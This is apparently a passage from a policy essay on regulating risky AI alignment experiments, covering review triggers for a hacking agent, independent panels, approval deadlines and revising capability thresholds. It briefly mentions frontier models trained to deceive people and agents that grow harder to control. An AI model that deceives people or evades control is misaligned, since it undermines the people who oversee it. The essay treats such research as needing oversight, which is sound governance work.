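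The triggers would also cover the hacking agent, since its makers expect it to become more capable. Reviewers could ask the laboratory to say in advance which result would show that the agent had become easier to control, and to measure its hacking ability before and after. If hacking improved a lot and control did not, it would be hard to keep calling the project alignment research. Reviewers would still miss some cases, because some methods improve both control and hacking ability, and a secret laboratory could report its results selectively. National security exemptions would also have to be narrower than they are now, or the laboratory would never have to register.

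Good reviewers would be scarce because the people best able to judge a public institute's alignment experiments have conflicts of interest. The institute's staff should not approve their own work, and researchers at AI companies have employers with a stake in the outcome. Academics and non-profits could supply most of a panel, and governments could lend each other experts. The panel shouldn't answer to the officials who control what the institute publishes, or they could use safety reviews as another way to suppress research they dislike.

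Ordinary projects could go ahead automatically if the reviewers missed a deadline of, say, 30 days. Projects involving a frontier model trained to deceive people should need explicit approval, because letting them go ahead by default would be reckless. The list of triggers also needs frequent revision. The US government reviews its list of pathogens every two years, which is reasonable for organisms that change slowly. If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years, so a threshold set for today's frontier would soon cover models that anyone can download. The law should let the panel raise that threshold without waiting for the legislature.
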